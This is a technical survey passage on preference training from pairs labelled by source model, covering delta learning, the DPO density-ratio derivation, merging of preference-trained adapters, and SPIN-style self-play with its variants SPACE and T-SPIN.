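Xu and colleagues took their chosen responses from models much stronger than the one they were training. Geng and colleagues asked whether that is necessary. Their delta learning hypothesis concerns a model $M$ and the quality $\mu(x,y)$ of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. It holds that there are natural preference pairs with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$ for which two things are true:

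- The chosen response $y_w$ is no better than what $M$ can already write, so SFT on it doesn't help and may do harm.
- Preference training on the pair nevertheless improves $M$ beyond the quality of $y_w$.

The "delta" is how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. The intuition is that this difference indicates a direction of improvement, and a strong model can move in that direction from its current level.

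In a pilot experiment, they removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. They then trained two Llama models on what was left, either by SFT on the chosen responses or by DPO on the pairs. These are averages over eight benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | SFT on chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
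| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT made both models worse, presumably because it taught them to imitate weaker ones. DPO on the same data made both slightly better.

UltraFeedback's labels come from ratings, so the pilot didn't test source labels. To test them, Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its 3B sibling answer 50,000 prompts, then trained the 8B model to prefer its own responses. The 8B model had written every chosen response itself, so it had no better examples to learn from. Its average still rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain of 0.4 is small, but the result with reversed labels suggests that it came from the order of the labels rather than from preference training in general. A separate test that varied only the number of bold headings gave a much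 larger effect.

The main experiment replaced the preference data for Tülu 3, the open post-training recipe. The Tülu 3 developers had collected responses to about 271,000 prompts from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters. They then used GPT-4o to score the responses and determine which one in each pair was chosen, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but used one small model for every chosen response and the next smaller model in the same family for every rejected one, so the labels depended only on model size. Removing duplicate prompts left 264,806 pairs. With a 3B model generating the chosen responses, producing the data took about 6% of the original computation.

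| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 57.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | various strong models | 63.0 |

Averaged over 11 benchmarks, pairs from Qwen-2.5-3B and 1.5B did as well as the original data, although GPT-4o had rated the original chosen responses higher, at 4.44 out of 5 compared with 3.98. The Qwen pairs' 0.4-point lead is better described as a tie than a win. About 0.3 points of it come from AlpacaEval 2, a later version of the benchmark that Xu and colleagues used, in which a language model is again the judge. AlpacaEval 2 also accounts for about a third of the total gain over Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

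The chosen models are also weak only on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they score between 39.6 and 63.1, well above Tülu-3-8B-SFT's 31.2, so Tülu's improvement there, to between 39.9 and 42.6, could be ordinary learning from stronger models. GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, offers better evidence for the hypothesis. Qwen-2.5-1.5B solves 66.2% and Qwen-2.5-0.5B solves 39.2%, yet pairs from these two models raised Tülu from 76.0% to 79.8%. Tülu already scored well above both models, so it could hardly have improved by copying them.

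Geng and colleagues read some of the pairs from Qwen-2.5-3B and 1.5B and found no single respect in which the 3B model was always better. Sometimes it solved a problem that the 1.5B model got wrong, and sometimes it gave more detail or showed its reasoning where the smaller model only stated an answer. The rejected responses were longer on average (777 tokens versus 709), possibly because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit.

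The result also held with another open starting model and another training method. Training on pairs from the same two Qwen models raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, while its original preference data brought it to 54.8. SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, brought Tülu to 62.4. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o made little difference to the average, though the safety results were less reassuring than the capability results.

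Several of the researchers work at the Allen Institute for AI, which later used the construction for part of the preference data behind OLMo 3, its next family of open models. Other developers have since reused that data, known as DOLCI. In *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models Wolof, the main common language of Senegal, then trained them with DPO on 233,804 DOLCI pairs to reinforce their general abilities as assistants. The pairs cover instruction following, knowledge, coding, mathematics and safety, and none are in Wolof.

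### How large the quality gap should be

To find out which pairs of models work best, Geng and colleagues took seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs. The larger model always wrote the chosen responses. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model from 1 to 5, and a dataset's quality gap was the difference between its two models' average scores. The researchers trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each dataset and evaluated it on the same 11 benchmarks.

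Larger gaps generally produced better models up to a gap of about 0.55 points, after which performance levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve. Its gap and that of Qwen-2.5-3B over 1.5B were both past this point, which would explain why the two datasets gave similar results even though their chosen responses differed in quality.

Two datasets, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made Tülu worse than it was before training. Their chosen responses were the best available in the experiment, so high-quality chosen responses are not enough to prevent a decline. During training, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less probable, which the DPO loss permits. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model being trained could write, because the model then learns to avoid good behaviour. They did not test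 this explanation.

CoMerge's quality gap may also be small, since its merged model is nearly as good as the experts. But its rejected responses are roughly at the level of the model being trained, not far above it, so CoMerge doesn't reproduce the conditions that harmed Tülu.

The quality of the chosen responses mattered less than one might expect. Geng and colleagues compared the most successful dataset for each of the six models that wrote chosen responses. Using Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which is much weaker than Tülu, gave a smaller gain than its quality gap would predict. Once the chosen model was about as good as Tülu, a better one added little. Even the 72B model had no large advantage over the 3B model, although picking the best result should have favoured it, because it could be paired with six models and the 3B model with only two. SFT helped only when the responses came from models stronger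 than Tülu, and its gains kept increasing with their strength. Even so, SFT on the 72B model's responses gained less than DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been through SFT on strong data, however, which probably left less for further SFT to add.

Xu and colleagues' results fit this account only partly. When GPT-4 wrote the chosen responses, taking the rejected ones from a weaker model worked better, as the account predicts. But pairs that preferred GPT-4 to ChatGPT also worked better than pairs that preferred ChatGPT to InstructGPT, even though the gap between GPT-4 and ChatGPT was smaller on AlpacaEval. ChatGPT's responses should already have been good enough for a model as weak as LLaMA-7B to learn from. One possible reason is that GPT-4 was also the judge and may have favoured models that had learned to write like it.

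The 0.55 figure is therefore a finding about one starting model, one family of source models and one judge's scoring scale. Developers working with other models could reasonably expect gains to level off at some point, but would have to find that point themselves.

### A theorem about weaker teachers

Geng and colleagues also proved that learning from two weaker teachers is possible in logistic regression, a far simpler setting than language modelling. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. A hidden direction $\theta^*$ determines the correct label, which is 1 if $\langle\theta^*,x\rangle \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. Every model is also a direction $\theta$ and labels inputs by the same rule, so its accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$:

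$$\text{accuracy}(\theta) = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\alpha, \qquad \alpha = \cos(\theta,\theta^*)$$

An $\alpha$ of 1 means perfect accuracy and an $\alpha$ of 0 means guessing.

The student starts at $\theta_0$ with alignment $\alpha_0$. For each input, a teacher $\theta_c$ supplies the chosen label $y_c$ and a weaker teacher $\theta_r$ supplies the rejected label $y_r$. The only assumption about their abilities is that $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$. Both may be worse than the student, and on some inputs the weaker teacher will be right and the stronger one wrong. Training minimises a simple preference loss:

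$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)$$

For a single input, the resulting step is proportional to $(y_c - y_r)\,x$. If the teachers agree, the step is zero. If they disagree, the student moves towards the stronger teacher's answer, whether or not it is correct. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

$$v_\Delta = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

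The part of $v_\Delta$ that lies along $\theta^*$ has size $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive, so it always helps. The rest of $v_\Delta$ reflects the teachers' errors and may do harm. The theorem requires the help to outweigh the harm:

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\big\langle \tilde\theta_0^{\perp},\, v_\Delta^{\perp}\big\rangle \;>\; 0$$

Here $\tilde\theta_0$ is the student's direction scaled to length one, and $\perp$ marks the part of a vector perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The useful signal grows with the difference between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The subtracted term is large when the teachers' errors worsen errors the student already makes.

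If $\kappa$ is positive and $d$ is large enough, then training with a suitable batch size, learning rate and number of steps improves the student with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any chosen failure probability $\delta$:

$$\cos(\theta_T,\theta^*) > \cos(\theta_0,\theta^*) + \Theta(\kappa^2)$$

where $\theta_T$ is the student after $T$ steps and $\Theta(\kappa^2)$ means an amount on the order of $\kappa^2$. A corollary adds that most pairs of teachers satisfy the condition when $d$ is large. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so randomly oriented teacher errors rarely line up with the student's.

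For example, suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. Geng and colleagues show that at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student when $d$ exceeds 2,000. The three accuracies correspond to alignments of 0.809, 0.588 and 0.309, so the useful signal is $(0.588 - 0.309)(1 - 0.809^2) \approx 0.096$. With random errors, the harmful term is typically about 0.013 in size in 2,000 dimensions, but about 0.2 in ten dimensions, where it would often outweigh the signal.

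The improvement in this example is tiny. If all the errors are exactly at right angles to one another, the same formulas give a best achievable accuracy of about 80.2%. Training beyond that point makes the student worse. With unlimited training, its direction approaches $v_\Delta$, which is about 57% accurate, below both teachers. The student can improve more if the teachers make mostly the same errors, because shared errors cancel in the subtraction. That may be one reason to take both models from the same family.

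In the theorem's logistic regression setting, a pair has no effect when the two teachers agree, because their labels are identical. Two language models can agree on an answer but word it differently, so DPO on pairs labelled by source can still push the trained model towards the stronger model's length, format or phrasing.

The corollary also assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. Language models learn from overlapping data and often share misconceptions, so the harmful term could be much larger than for random directions. There may also be no single direction of improvement. A stronger model might be better at mathematics but worse at refusing dangerous requests, so the difference between the two models would point towards both better mathematics and worse refusals.

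The theorem's loss also weights every disagreement equally, whereas DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly. The theorem's setting has only two labels, so making one less probable makes the other more probable. A language model has many possible responses, so both responses in a pair can lose probability to text that neither teacher wrote, as happened when 72B's responses were preferred to 32B's. The theorem shows that two weak teachers can provide a useful direction and explains why a larger difference between them helps. It doesn't predict the plateau at 0.55 or estimate how much a language model will gain.

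### Combining several pairs of models

If one pair of weak models improves a stronger one, several pairs might improve it further. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* with a method called Preference Delta Aggregation. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each pair of models and then merged the adapters. A LoRA adapter is a small set of additional weights that is trained while the original model stays frozen. It represents the change to each weight matrix as the product of two much thinner matrices. Unlike CoMerge, this method finishes all preference training before merging.

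For knowledge and reasoning, Sun and colleagues built pairs from the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K using three model families: Llama-3.2 (3B over 1B), Qwen3 (4B over 1.7B) and DeepSeek-R1 (7B over 1.5B). For a second task, answering questions through a series of searches, they used 8,000 questions and four model families. They report that all these source models scored below Qwen3-8B, the main model they trained.

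| Training of Qwen3-8B | Knowledge and reasoning | Search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 50.7 |
| Best single pair of models | 77.2 | 53.7 |
| All pairs mixed in one training run | 74.9 | 52.8 |
| Separate adapters, plain average | 76.5 | 56.9 |
| Separate adapters, TIES-Merging | 77.7 | 57.4 |
| Separate adapters, Geometric Alignment Merging | 79.3 | 58.0 |

Training on all the pairs mixed together did worse than training on those from the best pair of models alone. Training on two sets of pairs in sequence did worse still, scoring 71.0 and 47.9, below the untrained model on both tasks. Sun and colleagues attribute these failures to conflicting updates and forgetting. Dilution may also have hurt the mixed run, since the Llama pairs took the place of more useful data, and training on them alone raised the knowledge and reasoning score by only 0.8 points.

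The advantage of merging is clear for search, where even a plain average of the adapters beat the best single pair by 3.2 points. For knowledge and reasoning, a plain average fell short of the best single pair, and TIES-Merging exceeded it by only 0.5. Most of the benefit there depends on the new merging method, Geometric Alignment Merging. It addresses the fact that two adapters can make similar changes but describe them in differently rotated coordinates, so that averaging their components mixes up unrelated directions. The method splits each adapter's weight change into two sets of directions and a matrix of magnitudes:

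$$\Delta W_i = U_i S_i V_i^{\top}$$

It then rotates $U_i$ and $V_i$ to match those of a reference adapter as closely as possible and adjusts $S_i$ to keep the overall change the same. Finally, it averages each of the three parts across adapters and multiplies the averages together.

An analysis of 500 search questions suggests that preferring a stronger model's responses can teach some habits at the expense of others, even when the average score improves, and that merging can reduce the imbalance. Qwen3-8B originally verified information in 57.2% of cases and adapted its searches to earlier results in 23.6%. Training on pairs from Search-R1, a family of models trained to search, raised adaptive searching to 88.9% but cut verification to 5.3%. Training on pairs from Qwen3 raised verification to 75.9% but cut adaptive searching to 14.7%. Merging the two adapters produced 61.2% verification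 and 56.7% adaptive searching.

In the search experiment, Sun and colleagues removed badly formatted responses from the chosen side but kept them on the rejected side, so training could use formatting as a cue in addition to the source labels. They also had to replace DPO because it reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97% to 83%. They used ORPO instead, which combines a preference loss with imitation of the chosen response, and the share returned to 97%.

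Their absolute scores also need some caution. They report 78.2 on MATH for an 8B Tülu 3 model before their training, while Geng and colleagues report 42.6 for the 8B Tülu 3 model after DPO. The two groups' GSM8K scores are close, at 85.1 and 84.2. Different MATH problems or prompting may explain some of the gap on MATH, but the gap is too large to treat the two sets of results as comparable.

Some pairs of models didn't yield useful preference data even before merging. ZeroSearch is a family of search models that learned from simulated search results instead of a real search engine. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the outputs of ZeroSearch's 7B model to those of its 3B model, Qwen3-8B's score on multi-step questions fell by 1.3 points. They suspect that the two models had learned different skills because their training simulations differed in difficulty, so the larger model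 wasn't simply a better version of the smaller one. Another family of search models, which had learned from their own simulated searches, failed in a similar way.

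## What training on source labels rewards

When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, DPO rewards text that is typical of the first model and atypical of the second. It rewards correct answers only to the extent that the first model gives them more often, and the same is true of long answers, a heading format or a favourite opening phrase. A short calculation shows this, and also shows how the trained model can exaggerate the traits that distinguish the first model from the second.

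### What DPO learns from two sources

Call the source of the chosen responses E and the source of the rejected ones M, for expert and merged model, although any two sources will do. For a given prompt, E writes response $y$ with probability $p_E(y)$ and M writes it with probability $p_M(y)$. Now suppose an observer sees two responses, $a$ and $b$, with the labels hidden. Either E wrote $a$ and M wrote $b$, which has probability $p_E(a)\,p_M(b)$, or E wrote $b$ and M wrote $a$, which has probability $p_E(b)\,p_M(a)$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $a$ is the chosen response are the first product divided by the second. Taking logarithms gives

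$$\log\frac{P(a \text{ is chosen})}{P(b \text{ is chosen})} = \log\frac{p_E(a)}{p_M(a)} - \log\frac{p_E(b)}{p_M(b)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with $\log(p_E/p_M)$ as the hidden score. The model is a drastic simplification for human labellers, but it holds exactly for source labels. The score measures how much more likely E is than M to produce a response, not how good the response is.

DPO predicts these log-odds with its margin, the difference between two terms of the form $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Its loss is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies. With enough data, training therefore makes $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equal to $\log(p_E/p_M)$ plus a constant, and the ideal trained model is

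$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_E(y\mid x)}{p_M(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula assumes that the two responses are independent draws, that there are unlimited pairs covering every relevant response, and that the model is flexible enough to represent any distribution. CoMerge meets only the first assumption. It has one pair per prompt, so the merged model has to generalise from other prompts to learn what separates the sources. Zheng and colleagues also let training adjust only 1,445 coefficients. The formula is therefore more useful for showing the direction in which source labels push a model than for predicting where it will end up.

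If the reference model is M and $\beta = 1$, then M cancels and the result is E. In this ideal case, DPO produces the same model as SFT on unlimited responses from E. With a larger $\beta$, the result lies between M and E, and with a smaller one it goes past E. With the common setting of $\beta = 0.1$, which CoMerge also uses, the exponent is 10. A response that E writes twice as often as M does would gain a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ over a response that both write equally often.

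Actual training runs stop far short of this. Two models' long responses are usually easy to tell apart. For example, if E gives each token of a 500-token response 5% more probability than M does, the whole response is about 40 billion times more probable under E. But a pair's influence on training shrinks as its margin grows, so a few conspicuous differences may bring that influence close to zero before the model learns the subtler ones. If the conspicuous differences are stylistic, the model may learn style first.

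The reference can also be a third model. Geng and colleagues used Tülu as the reference when they trained it to prefer a 3B Qwen model's responses to those of a 1.5B one. In this case, the formula multiplies Tülu's probabilities by a power of the ratio between the two Qwen models' probabilities. The formula doesn't include the Qwen models' absolute quality, which is why a pair of weaker models can improve a stronger one. But the ratio includes every difference between the two models, including those unrelated to quality.

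### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: a correct answer in the expert's style, a correct but plain answer, and a wrong answer. M is the reference model and $\beta = 0.5$, so the exponent is 2. The probabilities are invented.

| Response | M | E | Ratio $p_E/p_M$ | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the expert's style | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 0.89 |
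| Correct but plain | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The first response's value is $0.20 \times 3^2 = 1.80$, and the other two are 0.08 and 0.13. Dividing each of the three by their total, 2.01, gives the last column.

The trained model is correct 93% of the time, compared with 70% for M and 80% for E, so it would beat both on a benchmark that counts correct answers. But the probability of the plain answer, which is perfectly acceptable, has fallen from 50% to 4% and is now lower than that of the wrong answer.

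Out of 1,000 pairs, about 100 have a wrong answer from E and a plain answer from M, so their labels mark the wrong answer as chosen. Only about 60 have a plain answer from E and a wrong one from M. When a pair contains one of each, the wrong answer is therefore more likely to be E's, and DPO learns to prefer it. This happens even though E makes fewer mistakes than M, because the proportional drop in plain answers from M to E is even larger.

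The plain answer is also the chosen response in a fifth of all pairs, yet it loses most of its probability. So DPO can make a response less likely even when E sometimes produces it and it is the chosen response in some pairs.

The smaller $\beta$ is, the more often the ideal model gives the expert-style answer. With $\beta = 2$, the three probabilities are 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27, so the model still gives the plain answer some of the time, but it is correct only 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives the expert-style answer more than 99.9999% of the time. In this example, a developer who chose $\beta$ by accuracy alone would pick the smallest value available, and a user who wanted just the number would rarely get it.

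### How much style is worth

The example is kind to E in one way, because it has no wrong answers in the expert's style. A fairer version treats correctness and style as independent. Suppose E is correct 80% of the time and M 70%, while E uses a certain style 70% of the time and M 20%. The score $\log(p_E/p_M)$ then splits into two parts that simply add up. Being correct instead of wrong is worth

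$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \log\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.54$$

and using E's style instead of M's is worth

$$\log\frac{0.7}{0.3} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx 2.23$$

Training on source labels rewards E's style about four times as much as correctness, so a wrong answer in E's style outscores a correct one in M's. With M as the reference and $\beta = 0.5$, the ideal trained model is correct 87% of the time and uses E's style 96% of the time. Wrong answers in E's style double from 6% to 12% of all responses.

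Each feature's reward therefore equals the difference between the two sources' log-odds of showing it. If both sources show it equally often, the reward is zero, however much users care about it. If M shows it more often, the reward is negative. Quality is rewarded like any other feature, so a developer who wants it to dominate has to find two sources that differ in quality and little else. One check, described in the section on safety, is how well a classifier can guess a response's source from its style.

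This may help explain why the rejected responses in CoMerge improved instruction following and little else. Tuned Task Arithmetic kept about 87% of the expert's score in that domain and about 97.5% in the others. If each expert succeeds 80% of the time (an assumption for illustration), the reward for success is about 0.56 in instruction following, nearly five times the 0.12 elsewhere. The merge that wrote the rejected responses was untuned, so its actual gaps would be different. Style is also hard to separate from quality on IFEval, because a response that ends with the required phrase scores better.

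### Published versions of the argument

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, reach the same formula from another direction. They define the differential information distribution between two models as the ratio of their probabilities, rescaled to sum to one:

$$q_{\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(y) = \frac{\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y')/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}$$

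It describes what changed between the two models. If an update only made safe sentences more probable, the distribution would concentrate on safe sentences.

The paper's main theorems cover the case in which the reference model writes the chosen responses. The paper considers this case realistic because developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before running DPO. The theorems assume that the step from the rejected source to the reference has the same form as the step from the reference to the target, up to a power $\beta$. Under this assumption, DPO recovers the target exactly, and its log-ratio is the only form of reward that does.

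Won and colleagues tested this on small artificial distributions, where they could calculate the right answer. They made the target a sharper or flatter version of the reference and shifted the rejected source by a matching amount in the opposite direction. DPO came closer to the target than SLiC, ORPO, SimPO and Cal-DPO did. When they removed the reference model from the reward, training converged to the ratio distribution, as the theory predicts.

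Rearranging the formula gives the ideal source of rejected responses for a desired target $\pi^*$:

$$\pi_l(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model is E from the three-response example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the developer wants to halve its errors without changing the balance between expert-style and plain answers. The target probabilities are then 0.675, 0.225 and 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal rejected source has probabilities of 0.48, 0.16 and 0.36. It makes more mistakes than E but has the same three-to-one ratio of expert-style to plain correct answers. A rejected source that also wrote more plainly, like M, would teach the model to avoid plain answers.

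Calculating this distribution requires the target, and a developer who already had the target wouldn't need to train. Developers can still use the distribution as a standard for judging the available sources.

Won and colleagues also use the ratio distribution to explain why DPO often makes chosen responses less probable. They argue that learning the difference between two models sharpens the trained model when the difference is concentrated in a few kinds of response, and flattens it when the difference is spread over many kinds, so that even chosen responses lose probability. In their experiments on real preference data, the differences were mostly spread out. Learning these differences seemed important for following general instructions, while learning more concentrated ones helped with questions that test knowledge.

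### Overshooting the chosen responses

Geng and colleagues' test with bold headings is the clearest demonstration that a model can surpass its chosen responses. They took prompts from the Tülu 3 data and added an instruction to include bolded sections. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote all the responses under a stricter instruction to include an exact number of sections, and a program checked the count. Because the same model wrote both responses in each pair, the number of headings was almost the only systematic difference. Geng and colleagues then trained that model on the resulting 16,384 examples and counted the headings it wrote for new prompts.

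| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

In the 3-over-2 pairs, the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, while the untrained model wrote about six. Training the model to imitate the chosen responses reduced that number, but training it to prefer them to the rejected ones raised it to 81.1. In one response to a question about graph theory, the preference-trained model put nearly every word in bold. Reversing the labels lowered the number of headings to 1.1, fewer than either response in the pair had.

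The density-ratio formula explains why DPO rewarded headings here, since nothing else separated the two sides, but it doesn't explain why the count reached 81. Neither side of the data contains a response with 81 headings, or even six, so the ratio there is zero divided by zero. Taken literally, the formula would put all the probability on three headings. The model overshot further than that, generalising from "three is better than two" to "more is better".

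DPO isn't responsible for all of the exaggeration, either. SFT on responses with nine headings led to responses with 24.6, so this model was prone to adding too many headings even when it was only trained to imitate. Geng and colleagues' $\beta$ values of 5 and 10 are not cautious, despite their size, because their version of DPO averages log-probabilities over the tokens in a response. For a 500-token response, these values correspond to about 0.01 and 0.02 in ordinary DPO.

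The test shows that a trained model can go beyond the chosen responses in the trait they are meant to demonstrate. Most differences between real models are less extreme, and no sensible developer would want to maximise headings. Still, the effect is useful for a trait like accuracy in arithmetic and a problem for length or readiness to refuse.

### Preferring demonstrations to the model's own outputs

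In the methods described so far, a model writes the chosen responses. They can also come from an existing set of demonstrations, with the model in training as the rejected source. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, call their version of this SPIN, for self-play fine-tuning. It starts from a model that has already been through SFT. In each round, the current model $p_{\theta_t}$ answers prompts from the SFT dataset, and training then teaches the next model to prefer the dataset's response $y$ to the model's own response $y'$:

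$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

With the logistic loss $\ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$ that Chen and colleagues use, this is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Unlike in ordinary DPO, after each round the new model becomes the reference and generates the next rejected responses.

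They describe each round as a game in which one player tries to tell the dataset's responses from the model's, and the other tries to write responses that can pass for the dataset's. Both players are the same model at different stages. If training finds the best possible model in each round, the result is

$$p_{\theta_{t+1}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

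which is the density-ratio formula with the dataset as E and the current model as both M and the reference.

SPIN reaches a natural stopping point when the model's distribution matches the dataset's. The ratio is then 1 everywhere, and Chen and colleagues prove that the current model minimises the loss for any $\lambda$. If the distributions still differ, the current model doesn't minimise the loss for some $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this also limits how good the model can get, because SPIN aims to reproduce the dataset, not improve on it.

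One example in the SPIN paper is a question about the most popular form of transport for commuters in Southampton. The dataset's response opens with a disclaimer about lacking current data and then names buses. The original model gave made-up percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. After a round of SPIN, the model gave no percentages and opened with a disclaimer very like the dataset's. The new answer was more honest about the missing data, and the model had also learned a stock phrase. Both changes follow from the same pair, because the dataset's response differed from the original model's in both ways.

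For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on the Ultrachat200k dataset, and drew 50,000 prompts from the same dataset. Over four rounds of SPIN, the model's average on six tasks from the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about 1.04 together. The score on MT-Bench, a conversation test judged by a language model, rose from 5.94 to 6.78. Further SFT on the full dataset improved the leaderboard average by no more than a point. After two rounds, the SPIN model also scored higher than the same starting model trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs rated by GPT-4.

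Chen and colleagues present SPIN as a way to get more out of human-written data, but the Ultrachat200k dialogues used in this experiment came from OpenAI's models. The chosen responses thus came from a stronger model, as they did for Xu and colleagues, who preferred GPT-4's responses to those of weaker models. The result supports the claim that DPO can extract more from a fixed set of good responses than SFT can, but it doesn't show how well SPIN works with responses that people wrote.

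### Stability over several rounds

*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPIN's average score on leaderboard tasks peaked at iteration 2 and then fell. The paper attributes the fall to the shrinking gap between the model's responses and the dataset's. If the two responses are identical, their log-ratios cancel and the loss is the same for every possible model.

That is true of an individual pair with two identical responses, but such a pair has no effect on training, so it can't make a model worse. Even when the two distributions match, the responses in a pair usually differ, and either is equally likely to be labeled as preferred. With unlimited data, the logistic loss then has a clear minimum at the current model. With limited data, training can still fit chance patterns in the labels, which seems a more likely way for a vanishing gap between the distributions to do harm.

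Chen and colleagues' formula suggests another possible cause. It implies that each ideal round multiplies the model's deviation from the dataset, measured in log-probabilities, by $1 - 1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the model reaches the target in one round. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the factor is −1, so the model overshoots the target by as much as it had fallen short. In the three-response example, the first round would take the model from (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) to (0.89, 0.04, 0.07), and the second would return it to where it started. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the factor is −9, so the deviation would change sign and grow ninefold in every round.

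In practice, training rounds end long before they reach this ideal solution, which probably hides most of the effect. Chen and colleagues also reduced the effect by keeping the previous round's responses in the data, and they note that a larger $\lambda$ makes training more stable as the model nears its target.

SPACE replaces the comparison within a pair by a separate judgement on each response. With $\mu$ model-written responses for every one from the dataset, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a response $y$ is from the dataset as

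$$P(\text{dataset}\mid y) = \frac{1}{1+\mu\, e^{-r(y)}}, \qquad r(y) = \log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}$$

Training raises this probability for the dataset's responses and lowers it for the model's own. The DPO loss doesn't change if both log-ratios fall by the same amount, but here each response has its own term in the loss, so making the dataset's response less probable always raises its term, whatever happens to the model's own response. The reward also has no $\beta$ or $\lambda$ coefficient, so the exponent in the ideal solution is 1 and the target is the dataset's distribution, with no overshoot. This may contribute as much to SPACE's stability as the feature the paper emphasises.

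The reported gains are about 8 points on GSM8K, to 46.0%, and about 12 points on IFEval, to 35.9%. SPACE with 50,000 dataset responses also did better than SFT with 200,000.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, keep the comparisons but add a third response to each prompt, written by the initial model before any self-play. Their method, T-SPIN, trains the model to prefer the dataset's response $y$ to its latest response $y'$, and $y'$ to the initial model's response $y_0$:

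$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y')\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y') - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_0)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\alpha$ scales the log-probabilities, and $\beta$ is the weight of the second comparison, not the $\beta$ of DPO. When the latest model's responses become hard to distinguish from those in the dataset, the model can still learn from the second comparison, which is with the initial model. This comparison also labels responses by source, because it assumes that the newer model writes better responses than the original. That assumption is least certain when training has become unstable.

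T-SPIN also drops the reference model. In the SPIN runs reported in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, the dataset's responses came to have higher rewards than the model's own responses but lower probabilities. This can happen because SPIN's reward measures how much a response's probability has changed since the start of the round. A response that starts out very improbable can earn a high reward even if the model still hardly ever writes it. Without a reference model, the reward is the scaled log-probability, so a higher reward always means a higher probability.

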